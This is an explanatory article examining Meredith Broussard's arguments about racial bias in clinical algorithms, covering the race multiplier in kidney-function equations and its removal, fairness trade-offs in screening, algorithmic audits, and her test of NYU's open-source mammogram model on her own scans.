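# Meredith Broussard on medical algorithms, race correction and AI in cancer detection

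## What does Meredith Broussard argue about medical algorithms?

Meredith Broussard, a data journalist and AI researcher at New York University, writes about bias in computer systems. She argues that clinical algorithms can carry old ideas about race into treatment, and that people check them too little because they trust computers too much. Clinical algorithms are formulas, scores, flowcharts and programs that turn a patient's data into a number or a recommendation for doctors to act on. Her argument applies to both simple arithmetic formulas and machine learning models, which are programs whose rules are statistical patterns that a computer fits to example data.

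Broussard studied computer science at Harvard, worked at Bell Labs and the MIT Media Lab, left computer science for journalism and later combined the two, as she recounted in The Markup's *Confronting the Biases Embedded in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Her 2018 book *Artificial Unintelligence* introduced the word technochauvinism for the belief that computational solutions are superior to all others. *More than a glitch* (Broussard, 2023) applies the argument to facial recognition, criminal justice, school grading, disability and gender databases, then to medicine in chapters 8 and 9 of 11. "Diagnosing Racism" covers race in medical practice and its formulas, and "An AI Told Me I Had Cancer" describes how she ran her own mammograms through an open-source detection program.

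### The argument from data

Developers build a machine learning model by gathering as many past cases as they can and having a computer find mathematical patterns in them, which they can then use to predict or decide new cases. Broussard (2023) gave this as her whole explanation of AI in *Confronting Race, Gender and Ability Bias in Tech*, a talk in Cambridge, because the problem she sees starts with this process. The past cases come from a society with a long record of discrimination, so a model that captures their patterns will also capture the discrimination, even if nobody intends it. Her usual example is home loans in the United States. She says mortgage-approval algorithms there are 40 to 80 percent more likely to reject applicants of colour than white applicants because their training data recorded who had got mortgages in the past.

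That figure measures lenders' decisions, which is slightly different from what Broussard takes it to measure. It comes from an investigation by the reporter Emmanuel Martinez, summarised in The Markup's *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021). Martinez controlled for 17 factors in applications from 2019 and found that lenders were 40 to 80 percent more likely to turn down applicants of colour. He could not see the earlier decisions of the underwriting algorithms at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large US mortgage companies, and the public data had no credit scores. So there is good evidence of a racial gap in lending, but Broussard is inferring that an algorithm learned it from old loan files.

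Broussard uses mortgages to explain medical algorithms because it is easier to see there how past data shapes predictions. In *Bias in Healthcare AI* (2024), a podcast interview, she said that this influence is much harder to trace in breast cancer. The introduction to her 2022 interview with The Markup gives a closer medical parallel. Researchers who examined electronic health records found that Black patients' notes were more than twice as likely to contain derogatory descriptions such as "resistant" or "noncompliant". Developers often train medical programs on such records.

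Broussard argues that a biased decision is harder to notice once someone has put it into software, because the staff who use the software see only a number. In March 2023 she told the journalist Zoe Corbyn, in *Bias between the zeroes and ones*, that a racist decision in code "becomes difficult to see or eradicate". Technochauvinism makes this worse, because people who think computers are neutral have no reason to look for bias. Her example in Marketplace's *What happens when AI is entrusted with medical decisions?* (2023) is the proposal to let an algorithm choose who gets a donated kidney on the grounds that it will be objective, even though the kidney formula included an assumption about Black bodies for many years.

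Broussard called her book *More than a Glitch* because a glitch is a passing fault that somebody can patch, and she thinks the faults in these algorithms come from society and will keep coming back. She told Corbyn that better training data would help in principle, but for a case like mortgages "there isn't better data", since nobody has records from a fairer country.

This argument is most convincing when the model predicts a biased human decision, such as who got a loan. It is less convincing for cancer detection, where developers can label a training image by the result of a biopsy. If a cancer detection model does badly because its developers had too few scans from some group of women, more scans may well improve it. In the Cambridge talk, Broussard agreed that adding more women and more skin tones to the training data makes facial recognition more accurate. She still objected to police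 using it, because they direct it mostly at communities that they already watch too closely. Better data would not answer that objection, which is about how an accurate tool is used.

### Race as a social category

Broussard's other main claim is that race is a category society assigns, but doctors often treat it as a fact about the body. She illustrates this with a story in *Bias in Healthcare AI*. Her father was Black and her mother white, and her son looks white. When he was a baby, she took him to the doctor with a rash, and the doctor said it was strange because the rash is usually seen only in Black babies. She answered that they were Black. The doctor apologised, looked embarrassed and prescribed an ointment.

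The doctor had wrongly guessed the child's race from his appearance, then used that guess to judge his susceptibility. Broussard calls this use of race a "cognitive shortcut". She encountered it again after her own diagnosis, when she read that Black women are 40 percent more likely than white women to die of breast cancer and could not tell which group's odds applied to her.

Many doctors would agree with Broussard that race is not a biological category. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Race is Not Biology* (2025), the kidney specialist Deidra Crews points out that no blood test can establish that a person is Black. Disease can still be spread unevenly, and ancestry can sometimes matter. Broussard accepts that people inherit a predisposition to some conditions, but she objects that race is a poor stand-in for the genes in question. A gap in death rates between Black and white women is also real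 whatever its causes, and a doctor can take it seriously without assuming she can infer much from it about an individual patient.

Using race as a shortcut does the most harm when it is built into a clinical algorithm through race correction, which changes the algorithm's result according to the patient's recorded race. The kidney formula had such a correction, which Broussard traces to a belief from the time of slavery about Black muscle mass. A common lung test also has one. It alters the lung capacity that doctors expect of Black patients, which makes it harder for those patients to join the transplant list. In *Is the Patient Black?* (2025), The Markup counted 68 medical tools and treatments in which race or ethnicity still played some part in March 2025. Of these, 42 were risk calculators, 15 were medications, and most of the rest were devices and lab tests.

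### A formula and an image model

Broussard tends to discuss the kidney formula and the mammogram program together, as two cases of bias in technology. The two tools work quite differently, and a remedy for one may not help the other.

The older kidney equations, as Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* describes them, take four inputs: creatinine (a waste product in the blood that rises as the kidneys fail), age, sex, and whether the patient is Black. Leaving out the details, a formula of this type looks like

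result = f(creatinine, age, sex) × c

where c is 1 for most patients and somewhat more than 1 for patients whose record says "Black". Suppose c is 1.1, to pick a round number. Two patients of the same age and sex with the same blood test would then get 50 and 55, purely because of the box on the form. Set c to 1 for everyone and the second patient's result drops to 50, while nobody else's changes. Alternatively, statisticians can go back to the original data and fit a new f without race, in which case everybody's result may move a little. Either way the deletion does something, and anyone with a calculator can work out what.

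The National Football League did roughly this when, after a federal judge intervened, it took race out of the algorithm that set payouts to players with brain injuries. The algorithm had awarded Black players less. American Scientist (2023), reviewing Broussard's book, treats the change as a patch that leaves the larger pattern in place. That is fair, though the change was still worthwhile for the players concerned.

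A mammogram program's input is a grid of numbers, one for each dot in the image, and its output is a score. The patient's race is not an input, so there is no race correction to remove, but the program may still work better for some groups than for others. One possible reason is the training data. Developers often collect scans from a single hospital system, and because American neighbourhoods are segregated, its patients may include few people from some groups. Another possible reason is that the image itself may contain clues to the patient's race. Simonite (2021), in *These Algorithms Look at X-Rays—and Somehow Detect Your Race*, reported on a study in which algorithms could identify a patient's race from medical scans, and the researchers were not sure how. In Marketplace's *Would you trust a cancer screening by artificial intelligence?* (2024), Broussard described another study, in which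 models that were very accurate at their home hospital failed on scans from a different one. She suggested that a detail as small as the position of a label might be responsible.

The X-ray study shows that withholding patients' race from a program doesn't guarantee that it will treat everyone alike. But none of this proves that a given cancer program uses race in its scoring, because a model that could detect race from an image might not use it when looking for tumours. The only way to find out whether a program treats groups alike is to run it on patients from each group and compare the errors. This requires recording patients' race, so even people who want race out of the formulas have a reason to keep it in the test data.

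A formula's race correction can also carry over into a machine learning model. If a hospital builds a model on old records that contain race-corrected kidney results, removing the race column from the model's inputs does not remove the correction. Broussard warned about this in a 2022 interview with The Markup, saying that existing systems should be fixed before AI is built.

Broussard's point that code can hide a decision applies better to the image model than to the kidney formula. She told her Cambridge audience that the formula's multiplier was "kind of hidden". It surely was for patients, but critics could point to it because it was a visible term in a short equation. An image model contains millions of numbers, and nobody can identify the equivalent place in it.

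### Counting errors

Comparing a test's errors between groups requires four terms. A false negative is a negative result in someone who has the disease, and a false positive is a positive result in someone who does not. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

When a program gives a score, its rates of false positives and false negatives depend on the threshold, the score above which staff treat a result as suspicious. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. According to Zaringhalam's *Computers don’t diagnose the same way that doctors do*, Broussard said in a March 2024 lecture that medicine may do better to err towards false positives, since a false negative can keep a sick person from getting care. But false alarms mean more tests and some frightening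 weeks for healthy women, and nearly all women screened are healthy.

Being fair to two groups at once is difficult. Suppose a hypothetical program has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent in both group A and group B, but cancer is twice as common in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Women with cancer | 10 | 20 |
| Cancers flagged | 8 | 16 |
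| Cancers missed (false negatives) | 2 | 4 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 99 | 98 |
| Share of flagged women who have cancer | 7.5% | 14% |

The program is equally sensitive and specific for everyone, but the odds that a flagged woman has cancer differ between groups. A developer who wanted those odds to be the same for all the women would have to give up equal error rates, so somebody has to choose which of the two to equalize.

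### What she would do about it

In the 2024 lecture, Broussard said that, as a general rule, AI suits limited, low-stakes, mundane tasks. For other tasks, she likes the approach of the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses by risk and was still a proposal when she spoke to Corbyn. She considers face recognition low-risk when it unlocks a phone, because the user can enter a passcode if it fails, but high-risk when police use it. She would regulate police use or, preferably, end it. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet the AI expert*, she said she does not want a future in which developers fix the bias in AI and then use it everywhere.

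It isn't clear how this rule applies to a program that reads mammograms. Detecting cancer is a very high-stakes task, but in 2023 she told Marketplace that she was optimistic about AI assisting doctors, though not about AI replacing them. She seems to distinguish programs that offer a second look from those that make the decision.

The remedy she has most faith in is the algorithmic audit, an examination of an algorithm's inputs, code and outputs for error and bias in a particular use. Her fullest account is a 2023 essay, Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Investigate an Algorithm*. The auditors she has worked with, at the consulting company ORCAA, begin by asking what it would mean for the algorithm to work, and how it could fail and for whom. They write out the groups it might fail, including combinations such as darker-skinned women, and bring in people from the affected communities.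 Auditors inside a company can read the code and the training data. Journalists and regulators often have to work from outside, comparing what goes in with what comes out. (Broussard has a stake in this: she has consulted for ORCAA and helped it build an auditing platform.)

*The medical algorithmic audit* (2022) proposes much the same for hospitals. It suggests looking for patterns in a system's errors, testing subgroups of patients separately, and trying inputs chosen to make the system fail, with developers and users sharing responsibility for the work. Broussard is cautious about what audits can achieve. Her essay describes a New York City task force on the city's algorithms that broke up after about a year without ever getting the data it needed. She concludes that an institution must be able to reject a system that works badly.

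Audits raise the question of how much bias to allow in a medical algorithm. When Corbyn asked Broussard in 2023 whether medicine should set "acceptable thresholds" for bias, she declined to answer, saying she didn't think the world was ready for that conversation. She said people needed to become more aware of racism in medicine and "fix a few things about society" before freezing it in algorithms.

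One objection is that clinicians can't wait, because they have patients now and must choose between tools that are all imperfect. A hospital that sets no limit on bias has in effect accepted whatever bias its present tools have. Relying on doctors' unaided judgement doesn't avoid bias either, as the story of the rash shows. Broussard's own proposals also need a limit. In Undark's *Why AI Needs to Be Calibrated for Bias*, she said that a system "so biased as to be discriminatory" perhaps shouldn't be used, and an auditor applying that rule has to know how much bias is too much.

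Her position has some merit. An official figure for tolerable bias could easily become a target that developers meet and then forget, and the patients affected by the errors might have had no part in choosing it. These concerns are a good reason to involve those patients and revise the figure often, but a much weaker reason to delay the discussion, because the hospital will be using some tool in the meantime.

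## What did race correction do to kidney function estimates, and what changed when it was removed?

Broussard's main medical example is the race multiplier in the kidney function formula. Summarising her book's account in the Prindle Institute interview *Bias in Tech with Meredith Broussard*, she said that until 2021 the multiplier meant Black patients "had to be sicker" to get onto the kidney transplant list. She added that every lab in the world used the correction, and that millions of people gained access to life-saving treatment when it was removed. Her book describes it as one of several race corrections, which affect treatment ranging from painkillers to transplants.

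Broussard is right about the multiplier and the direction of the harm, but her claims about every lab and millions of people are overstated. The old belief about Black muscle mass also explains less about the multiplier than she suggests.

### Estimating kidney function from creatinine

The glomerular filtration rate is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly takes a series of blood and urine samples and possibly a night in hospital, as the kidney specialist Amaka Eneanya explained in WHYY's *How a clinical tool meant to predict kidney function*. Laboratories therefore estimate the rate from creatinine, which they can measure with only a blood sample.

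Muscles produce creatinine, so a muscular patient can have a high level even with healthy kidneys. The equations include age and sex largely because men and younger people tend to have more muscle, and so more creatinine for the same kidney function. Race was added as another adjustment of this kind. The MDRD equation of 1999 multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.210 (a 21 percent increase), and the CKD-EPI equation of 2009 multiplied it by 1.159 (a 16 percent increase), according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026).

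For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation is

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

Take a man of 55 with a creatinine of 3.5, which is very high. The creatinine term comes to 0.1936 and the age term to 0.6795, and multiplying them by 141 gives 18.5. If his record says "Black", the last term raises this to 21.5. (The unit is millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body size.)

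American patients can start accruing waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. So with the same blood test results, this man could start accruing time if he was white but not if he was Black.

The 2021 equation has no race term, and its developers fitted the other numbers again. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives it in full. For the same kind of patient it reduces to

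eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

which gives 19.8 whatever the man's race.

| Man of 55 | 2009, not Black | 2009, Black | 2021, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR at a creatinine of 3.5 | 18.5 | 21.5 | 19.8 |
| Creatinine at which eGFR reaches 20 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The new equation lowers kidney function estimates for Black patients and raises them for non-Black patients. A 55-year-old white man now has to be slightly sicker to qualify, with a creatinine of about 3.5 instead of 3.3.

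The waiting time a Black patient lost because of the multiplier depended on how fast his kidneys were failing. If this man's unadjusted result fell by 3 points a year, it would reach 20 about eleven months before his adjusted result did. Waiting time also starts when a patient begins dialysis, whatever the estimate, so people whose kidneys declined slowly could lose the most time.

One of Eneanya's relatives, who is Black, went a long time without a referral for transplant evaluation because his adjusted result was above 20, according to Consumer Reports' *Medical Algorithms Have a Race Problem*. Eneanya, a kidney specialist, persuaded him to change doctors. The new doctor ordered more tests, and her relative eventually got on the transplant list.

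### Where the multiplier came from

The 1999 equation came from a study of 1,628 people, 12 percent of them Black (about 195 people), according to Brigham and Women's Hospital. Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured filtration rate, so the researchers added the multiplier to account for the difference. They justified it partly with the theory that Black people have more muscle.

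In her 2022 interview with The Markup, Broussard linked the muscle theory to slavery and "the fetishization of Black male strength." She recommended Dorothy Roberts's work on race-based medicine for the full history. That history may well explain why doctors accepted the theory so readily, but it doesn't explain the creatinine gap, which was in the data and which any replacement equation would have to account for. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* attributes the difference more to culture than to biology. Diet is one possible cause, since eating meat raises creatinine.

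Even if the average gap is real, a multiplier is a crude way to handle it. A patient with one Black parent got either the full 16 percent adjustment or none. At one doctor's office, Broussard could tick only one box for race, though she wanted to tick both "Black" and "white" because the answer might affect her treatment. If muscle was the issue, a doctor could have looked at how muscular the patient was.

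### How medicine dropped it

In 2016 Melanie Hoenig was explaining eGFR to her students at Harvard Medical School when one of them asked why anyone would have a formula that gave healthier values to the people at greatest risk of kidney disease. She tells the story in WEDU's *When Machines Prescribe*. In March 2017 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston, stopped using the race multiplier.

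Efforts elsewhere largely stalled until 2020. After the killing of George Floyd, medical students and staff at many universities petitioned their hospitals to drop the correction, according to Scientific American's *Removing Bias from Devices and Diagnostics Can Save Lives*. Some large health systems did, but inconsistently. Neil Powe, chief of medicine at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital, worried that a patient could be diagnosed with kidney disease at one hospital but not at another down the street.

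*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that August, listed race-adjusted tools beyond kidney care, from heart surgery to obstetrics. It suggested that doctors ask three questions about each correction: whether the evidence for it is robust, whether there is a plausible causal mechanism, and whether using it would reduce health inequities or make them worse. The kidney multiplier had some evidence behind it but did badly on the other two questions.

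The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology had set up a joint task force in July 2020, with Powe as one of its chairs. It compared the alternatives on six criteria, including accuracy against measured kidney function and consequences for care, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. In 2021 it recommended that every laboratory in the United States switch to the new equation immediately.

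The transplant rules took longer to change. In June 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets them, required hospitals to use a race-free estimate for all new registrations. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that this did not help Black patients who were already on the list and might have joined it late. So in January 2023 the network ordered hospitals to search those patients' old records, work out when each would have qualified without the multiplier, and credit them with the lost time.

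Broussard's date of 2021 is therefore right for the equation but too early for the transplant list. She is wrong about "every lab everywhere in the world." *CYSTATIN C* notes that the European federation of laboratory medicine supports the 2009 equation without a separate value for Black patients. A European laboratory that follows this advice would give the man in the example an estimate of 18.5, whatever his race.

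### What happened to patients

Researchers in Boston estimated the effect of removing the multiplier from the records of 2,225 Black patients. Brigham and Women's Hospital reports that the removal would move 743 of them, a third, to a more severe stage of kidney disease and put 64 in the range for transplant referral. The researchers deleted the multiplier and left the rest of the equation unchanged. The 2021 equation makes a smaller change (1.7 points instead of 3 in the worked example), so it would reclassify fewer people.

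Powe had a more basic objection to reading too much into the study. He told KQED's *Is It Time for a Race Reckoning in Kidney Medicine?* that about 80 percent of the Black patients whose estimates were already low enough for referral hadn't been referred either. He also pointed out that racial gaps in kidney disease existed long before the multiplier was widely used. If he is right, changing the equation removes one obstacle but leaves most of the others in place.

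The Stanford study "Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough", which Stanford HAI describes as a first assessment of the change, supports him. After the switch, Black patients' estimates fell as expected, but the researchers found no meaningful change in referrals to kidney specialists or in visits to them (Stanford HAI, *Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms*, 2024). A lower estimate may not be enough to change whether a doctor makes a referral or whether the patient can get to the appointment.

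Waiting time is different because the transplant network applies the number directly. In March 2026, Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a study of the waiting-time credits, covering January 2022 to June 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reported that more than 21,000 Black candidates had received credits, with a median gain of 1.7 years. That is a large gain, since the average wait for a kidney is three to five years. The credits totaled 51,061 years.

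When the policy began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. It then declined slowly, but HCPLive gives the same rate of decline for other candidates, so there is no sign that the benefit to Black candidates was wearing off. The increase occurred both among people who joined the list before dialysis and among those who joined after, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated with Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients*.

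The researchers found no significant change in the transplant rate for other groups, even though kidneys are so scarce that a credit for one patient would be expected to push another back. L. Ebony Boulware, who wrote a commentary on the study, took this to suggest that the policy hadn't harmed those groups. A rise in the overall transplant rate at the time may have helped. The finding is about averages, though, and some individuals must have lost a place in the queue to a patient with a credit, but one can reply that they had held that place because of a faulty test.

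By the end of the study, 7,484 of the credited patients had received a kidney. Many of them would have received one without the credits, only later, so the credits did not cause all of these transplants.

Khazanchi was surprised that fewer than one in three Black candidates received a credit. (The study's published totals of 21,119 credits and 56,344 Black candidates give 37 percent, so he was presumably using a different base.) Some candidates didn't qualify because their kidney disease wasn't diagnosed until their kidneys failed. Others probably qualified, but nobody could document it. WHYY reported that staff at transplant centres often worked evenings and weekends searching for years-old test results, which might be at a different hospital in a different state.

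*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that, of 274 Black patients eligible for a credit at one hospital, 109 received one and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. The rest had already had a transplant, had left the list or had died. A remedy that depends on old blood tests works best for people who have had regular medical care, and they are probably not the people the system had treated worst.

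In a proposed class action, patients accuse the United Network for Organ Sharing, the non-profit that has long run the transplant system, of prolonging Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the adjustment. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports that the network has asked to be dismissed from the case, arguing that its policy was "silent" about how hospitals calculated the scores. The policy set a cutoff of 20 but left others to decide how to calculate the score.

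These findings make Broussard's "millions of people" hard to defend. By The Markup's count, about 92,000 Americans are on the kidney transplant list, and roughly 27,000 of them are Black. The new equation may well have changed the recorded stage of disease for a very large number of people, but the Stanford result gives reason to doubt that this changed treatment for most of them. Thousands of people on the transplant list did benefit, and their gain was large and well documented.

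### Was the old equation more accurate?

The best defence of the multiplier is that its designers were trying to make kidney function estimates accurate. An equation that ignores a real difference in creatinine will be wrong on average for some group. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 equation, compared the alternatives with directly measured filtration rates and published the median errors in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

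| Equation | Black participants | Non-Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The old equation overstated Black patients' kidney function, as its critics said. The new one understates it by about the same amount and is less accurate than the old one for everyone else. On this evidence, the new equation did not make the estimates more accurate overall.

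For a transplant rule, it is plainly better to underestimate kidney function than to overestimate it, because an overestimate delays a sick person's place on the waiting list, while an underestimate lets someone join a little early.

The benefit of removing race correction is less clear for medicines. Doctors lower the doses of many drugs, and avoid some altogether, when a patient's kidneys are weak. Consumer Reports warned that the old estimates could lead to doses that were too high for Black patients. The new ones could lead to doses that are too low or keep a patient off a useful drug, which could be serious with chemotherapy. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations nonetheless called in June for a nationwide move to race-free eGFR for medication decisions. One alternative, the 1976 Cockcroft-Gault equation, also has no race term, but its developers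 worked from a study of 249 white men.

An estimate that is too low could also rule out a willing Black kidney donor, who will often be a relative of a Black patient. Transplant centres normally test a donor's kidney function more directly before deciding, which should catch most of these errors unless the first estimate has already discouraged the donor.

The errors for individual patients are also much larger than the average errors. Researchers commonly judge these equations by the share of estimates that fall within 30 percent of the measured rate. If a patient's measured rate is 20, any estimate from 14 to 26 counts as a success. For a patient close to a cutoff, ordering a better test may matter more than the choice of creatinine equation.

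Cystatin C is a protein in the blood that the kidneys also clear, and its level depends much less on muscle than creatinine does. Equations that combine the two markers need no race term, and their errors are more similar for Black patients and everyone else. In *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, the average error of the combined equations was 1.8 points for both groups. The figure for Black participants is uncertain, with a range of more than 8 points, because few studies had tested them. Cystatin C also costs more than creatinine, and inflammation and steroids can distort it. Still, combining the markers is the strongest reply to the accuracy argument, because it replaces a guess about a patient's muscles with a second measurement. The 2021 task force wanted laboratories to use cystatin C more.

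### Should every race correction go?

The race correction in lung tests has a similar history. It lowers the capacity that doctors expect of Black patients, so damaged lungs can pass as normal. The National Academies' *History of Race-Based Clinical Algorithms and Their Impact on Achieving Health Equity* (2023) describes a direct link between this correction and slavery. Alabama Public Radio's *Race-adjusted medical test scores harm Black patients* (2026) reports that the correction can also make it harder to collect benefits for chronic disease. The American Thoracic Society has since changed its advice, which CERCA, a New York City coalition against race-based algorithms, counts among its successes. Dropping the correction has drawbacks too, since a worse lung score can keep someone out of a physically demanding job or make a surgeon reluctant to operate.

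By November 2026 a growing number of specialties and institutions had moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). A 2024 paper in *PNAS* by Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson gives a reason to keep some of them. They studied colorectal cancer risk in 77,836 adults. Family history, an important warning sign, predicted the disease less well for Black participants, probably because their family histories were recorded less completely. A model without race therefore underestimated their risk. Adding race partly corrected this and put more Black people in the high-risk group, which could get more of them screened.

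The cancer model doesn't justify the kidney multiplier. Creatinine is measured in blood, so patchy family records don't affect it, and the multiplier made Black patients look healthier, while the cancer adjustment made them look more at risk. But the cancer model is evidence against the claim that race correction always harms the people it singles out. Race was making up for bad family history data in that model, and deleting it would have left the resulting errors uncorrected. Better family histories would be the proper fix, but until doctors have them, the race-blind model is more likely to miss Black patients who need screening.

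## What happened when Broussard ran her own mammograms through an AI?

Running her own mammograms through a cancer detection program took Broussard much more work than checking the kidney equation's race multiplier, which required only a calculator. The program missed her cancer on the first attempt and found it on the second. She describes the test in chapter 9 of her book and in an excerpt that Wired ran in March 2023. Advisory Board's *How one woman tested AI's ability to diagnose cancer* (2023) summarises the excerpt. Her account explains the practical obstacles and what people wrongly expect of AI well, but one patient's scans can't show how accurate the program was.

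### From screenshots to a red box

In late 2019 a routine mammogram showed an area of concern in Broussard's left breast, and further tests confirmed cancer. In her online medical record, she found a note that both a doctor and an AI had read the film. When she asked about it while seeing a surgeon for a second opinion, the surgeon snorted, called it a waste of time and said the cancer was visible to the naked eye. Broussard could see only blobs. She chose that surgeon and had a mastectomy.

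About a year later, healthy again, she went back to the note. She couldn't find out whose AI had read her scans, how well it worked or what it had found, she told Marketplace in 2024. So she used a different program, written by Krzysztof Geras, a colleague at New York University (NYU) who had put his code online. She calls the experiment a replication study, but that is a loose use of the term, because she didn't repeat the hospital's reading or Geras's own tests, which covered thousands of patients.

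Broussard took longer than she expected to get her own scans. Her medical record gave an error when she tried to download them, and when she asked for anonymised files, the download she was offered had someone else's name on it. Technical support offered to post her a CD, but she had no CD drive. She took screenshots instead, and her research assistant, Isaac Robinson, spent a few days getting the code to run. The AI found no significant sign of cancer.

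Broussard and Robinson then found two faults in the screenshots. The resolution was too low, and the files were in colour, although they looked black and white. A colour file stores three numbers for each pixel (for red, green and blue), and the program was written for one. Broussard gave in, asked for the CD and bought a drive. When Robinson ran the converted originals, the program drew a red box around the place where Broussard's cancer had been and gave the left breast a malignancy score of 0.213 on a scale from 0 to 1.

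Broussard thought this was low for something that could have killed her. When she called Geras, he thought it was "really high" and looked worried until she told him she'd had cancer and recovered.

### How the NYU program works

Broussard identifies the paper behind the code as *High-Resolution Breast Cancer Screening with Multi-View Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Geras, Wolfson and colleagues (2017). The program in that paper sorts a whole exam into one of three categories that radiologists use in their reports: incomplete (the patient needs more tests), normal, or benign finding. It doesn't give a malignancy score, so it can't have produced her result.

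The separate benign and malignant scores for each breast match the output of a later program from the same group. *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (Wu, Phang and colleagues, 2019), with Geras as last author, describes that program. Broussard probably read the first paper and ran the code from the second. She may instead have used a successor from *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020), but that one scores each image, not each breast.

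A standard exam has four images, showing each breast from above and from an angle at the side. The 2019 program processes all four at about 5.2 million pixels each, roughly a hundred times as many as a leading photo-recognition network used in 2015. The detail matters because a sign of cancer can be a cluster of tiny calcium specks, which may disappear when the image is shrunk.

The program has two stages. One network moves across each image in squares of 256 by 256 pixels and estimates how likely each square is to contain a malignant or a benign finding. This produces two maps of suspicious areas for each image. A second network takes the four full images together with their maps and returns a benign score and a malignant score for each breast. It processes the left and right breasts together, so it can pick up differences between them.

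The group's data included just over a million images from 229,426 exams of 141,473 patients, and the researchers held some back for testing. They labeled the images using biopsy reports, and radiologists outlined the biopsied spots. Because cancer is so rare in screening, biopsies had confirmed it in only 985 breasts.

Wu and colleagues reported accuracy mainly as an AUC, the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen breast with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen breast without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program 1. This program scored 0.895 on ordinary screening exams. The researchers also compared it with 14 readers, 12 of them attending radiologists, on 720 exams that included many difficult cases.

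| | AUC | Precision-recall AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 0.876 | 0.318 |
| Average reader | 0.778 | 0.364 |
| Program and reader averaged | 0.891 | 0.431 |

The readers did better than the program on the second measure, which gives more weight to how many of the flagged breasts really have cancer. The exams included only 62 breasts with cancer, and the readers had only the images, which isn't how radiologists normally work. The results are also from 2019 and cover a single research program, so they can't be used to judge the products that hospitals use now.

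### Why 0.213 is not a 21 percent chance

Broussard first thought her score of about 0.21 meant a 20 percent chance of cancer. Geras told her that it was only a score. To read it as a percentage, she would need to know it was calibrated, meaning that of all the breasts scoring about 0.21, about 21 in 100 had cancer. If 60 of 1,000 breasts with that score had cancer, the score would mean a 6 percent chance. If 600 did, it would mean 60 percent.

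A high AUC doesn't show that the scores match the true odds of cancer, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the developers halved every score, the AUC would stay the same, but the old and new scores couldn't both match the true odds. To check that, somebody has to count how many patients with each score have cancer, and count again where cancer is more or less common.

Broussard's score can be compared with the results for four sample exams in the instructions for the 2019 code. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy. In an exam with no findings, the two breasts scored 0.0099 and 0.0063, which helps explain why Geras thought Broussard's 0.213 was high. But the scores did not consistently rank cancer above benign findings. One breast with cancer scored 0.9000 and another only 0.0485, while a breast with nothing worse than a benign finding scored 0.2524,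 more than Broussard's.

A score leads to action only when someone sets a threshold. Geras couldn't remember his program's threshold but said it was lower than 0.2, so Broussard's score was above it. The sample exams cover eight breasts, three of them with cancer, and show what happens as the threshold falls.

| Threshold | Cancers flagged (of 3) | False alarms (of 5) | Broussard's 0.213 flagged? |
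|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.04 | 3 | 2 | Yes |

In the 2024 lecture that Zaringhalam reported, Broussard said that developers must decide how much risk to tolerate, and she leaned towards accepting more false positives to avoid false negatives. False positives put many healthy women through further tests. According to American figures from Wu and colleagues, of every 1,000 women who have a screening mammogram, 100 to 150 have to come back, 10 to 30 of those have a biopsy, and 2 to 12 have cancer.

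To reduce these false alarms, Geras and colleagues at NYU kept normal and abnormal scans in their natural proportions in the training data. They thought adding extra cancers might make a program recall women more often than necessary. Broussard favours erring towards false alarms, but developers don't always do so.

She also thinks an arbitrary scale is legally safer, because the program's creator or the hospital might be sued if it reported a 20 percent chance of cancer and was wrong. In *Bias in Healthcare AI* she added that a program that gives a diagnosis might count as a different kind of medical device, and that in 2020 the Food and Drug Administration had not yet worked out its rules for AI diagnosis.

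Fear of being sued may well affect how companies label their products, but it doesn't explain the NYU program's score. The instructions for the code call its outputs the "probability of benign and malignant findings", and researchers who feared being sued over a probability would hardly have used that word. If anything, the instructions encourage the mistake that Broussard made. The technical explanation is enough. The network produces a number between 0 and 1, and turning that number into real odds takes extra work that a research program can do without.

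### What one known cancer can show

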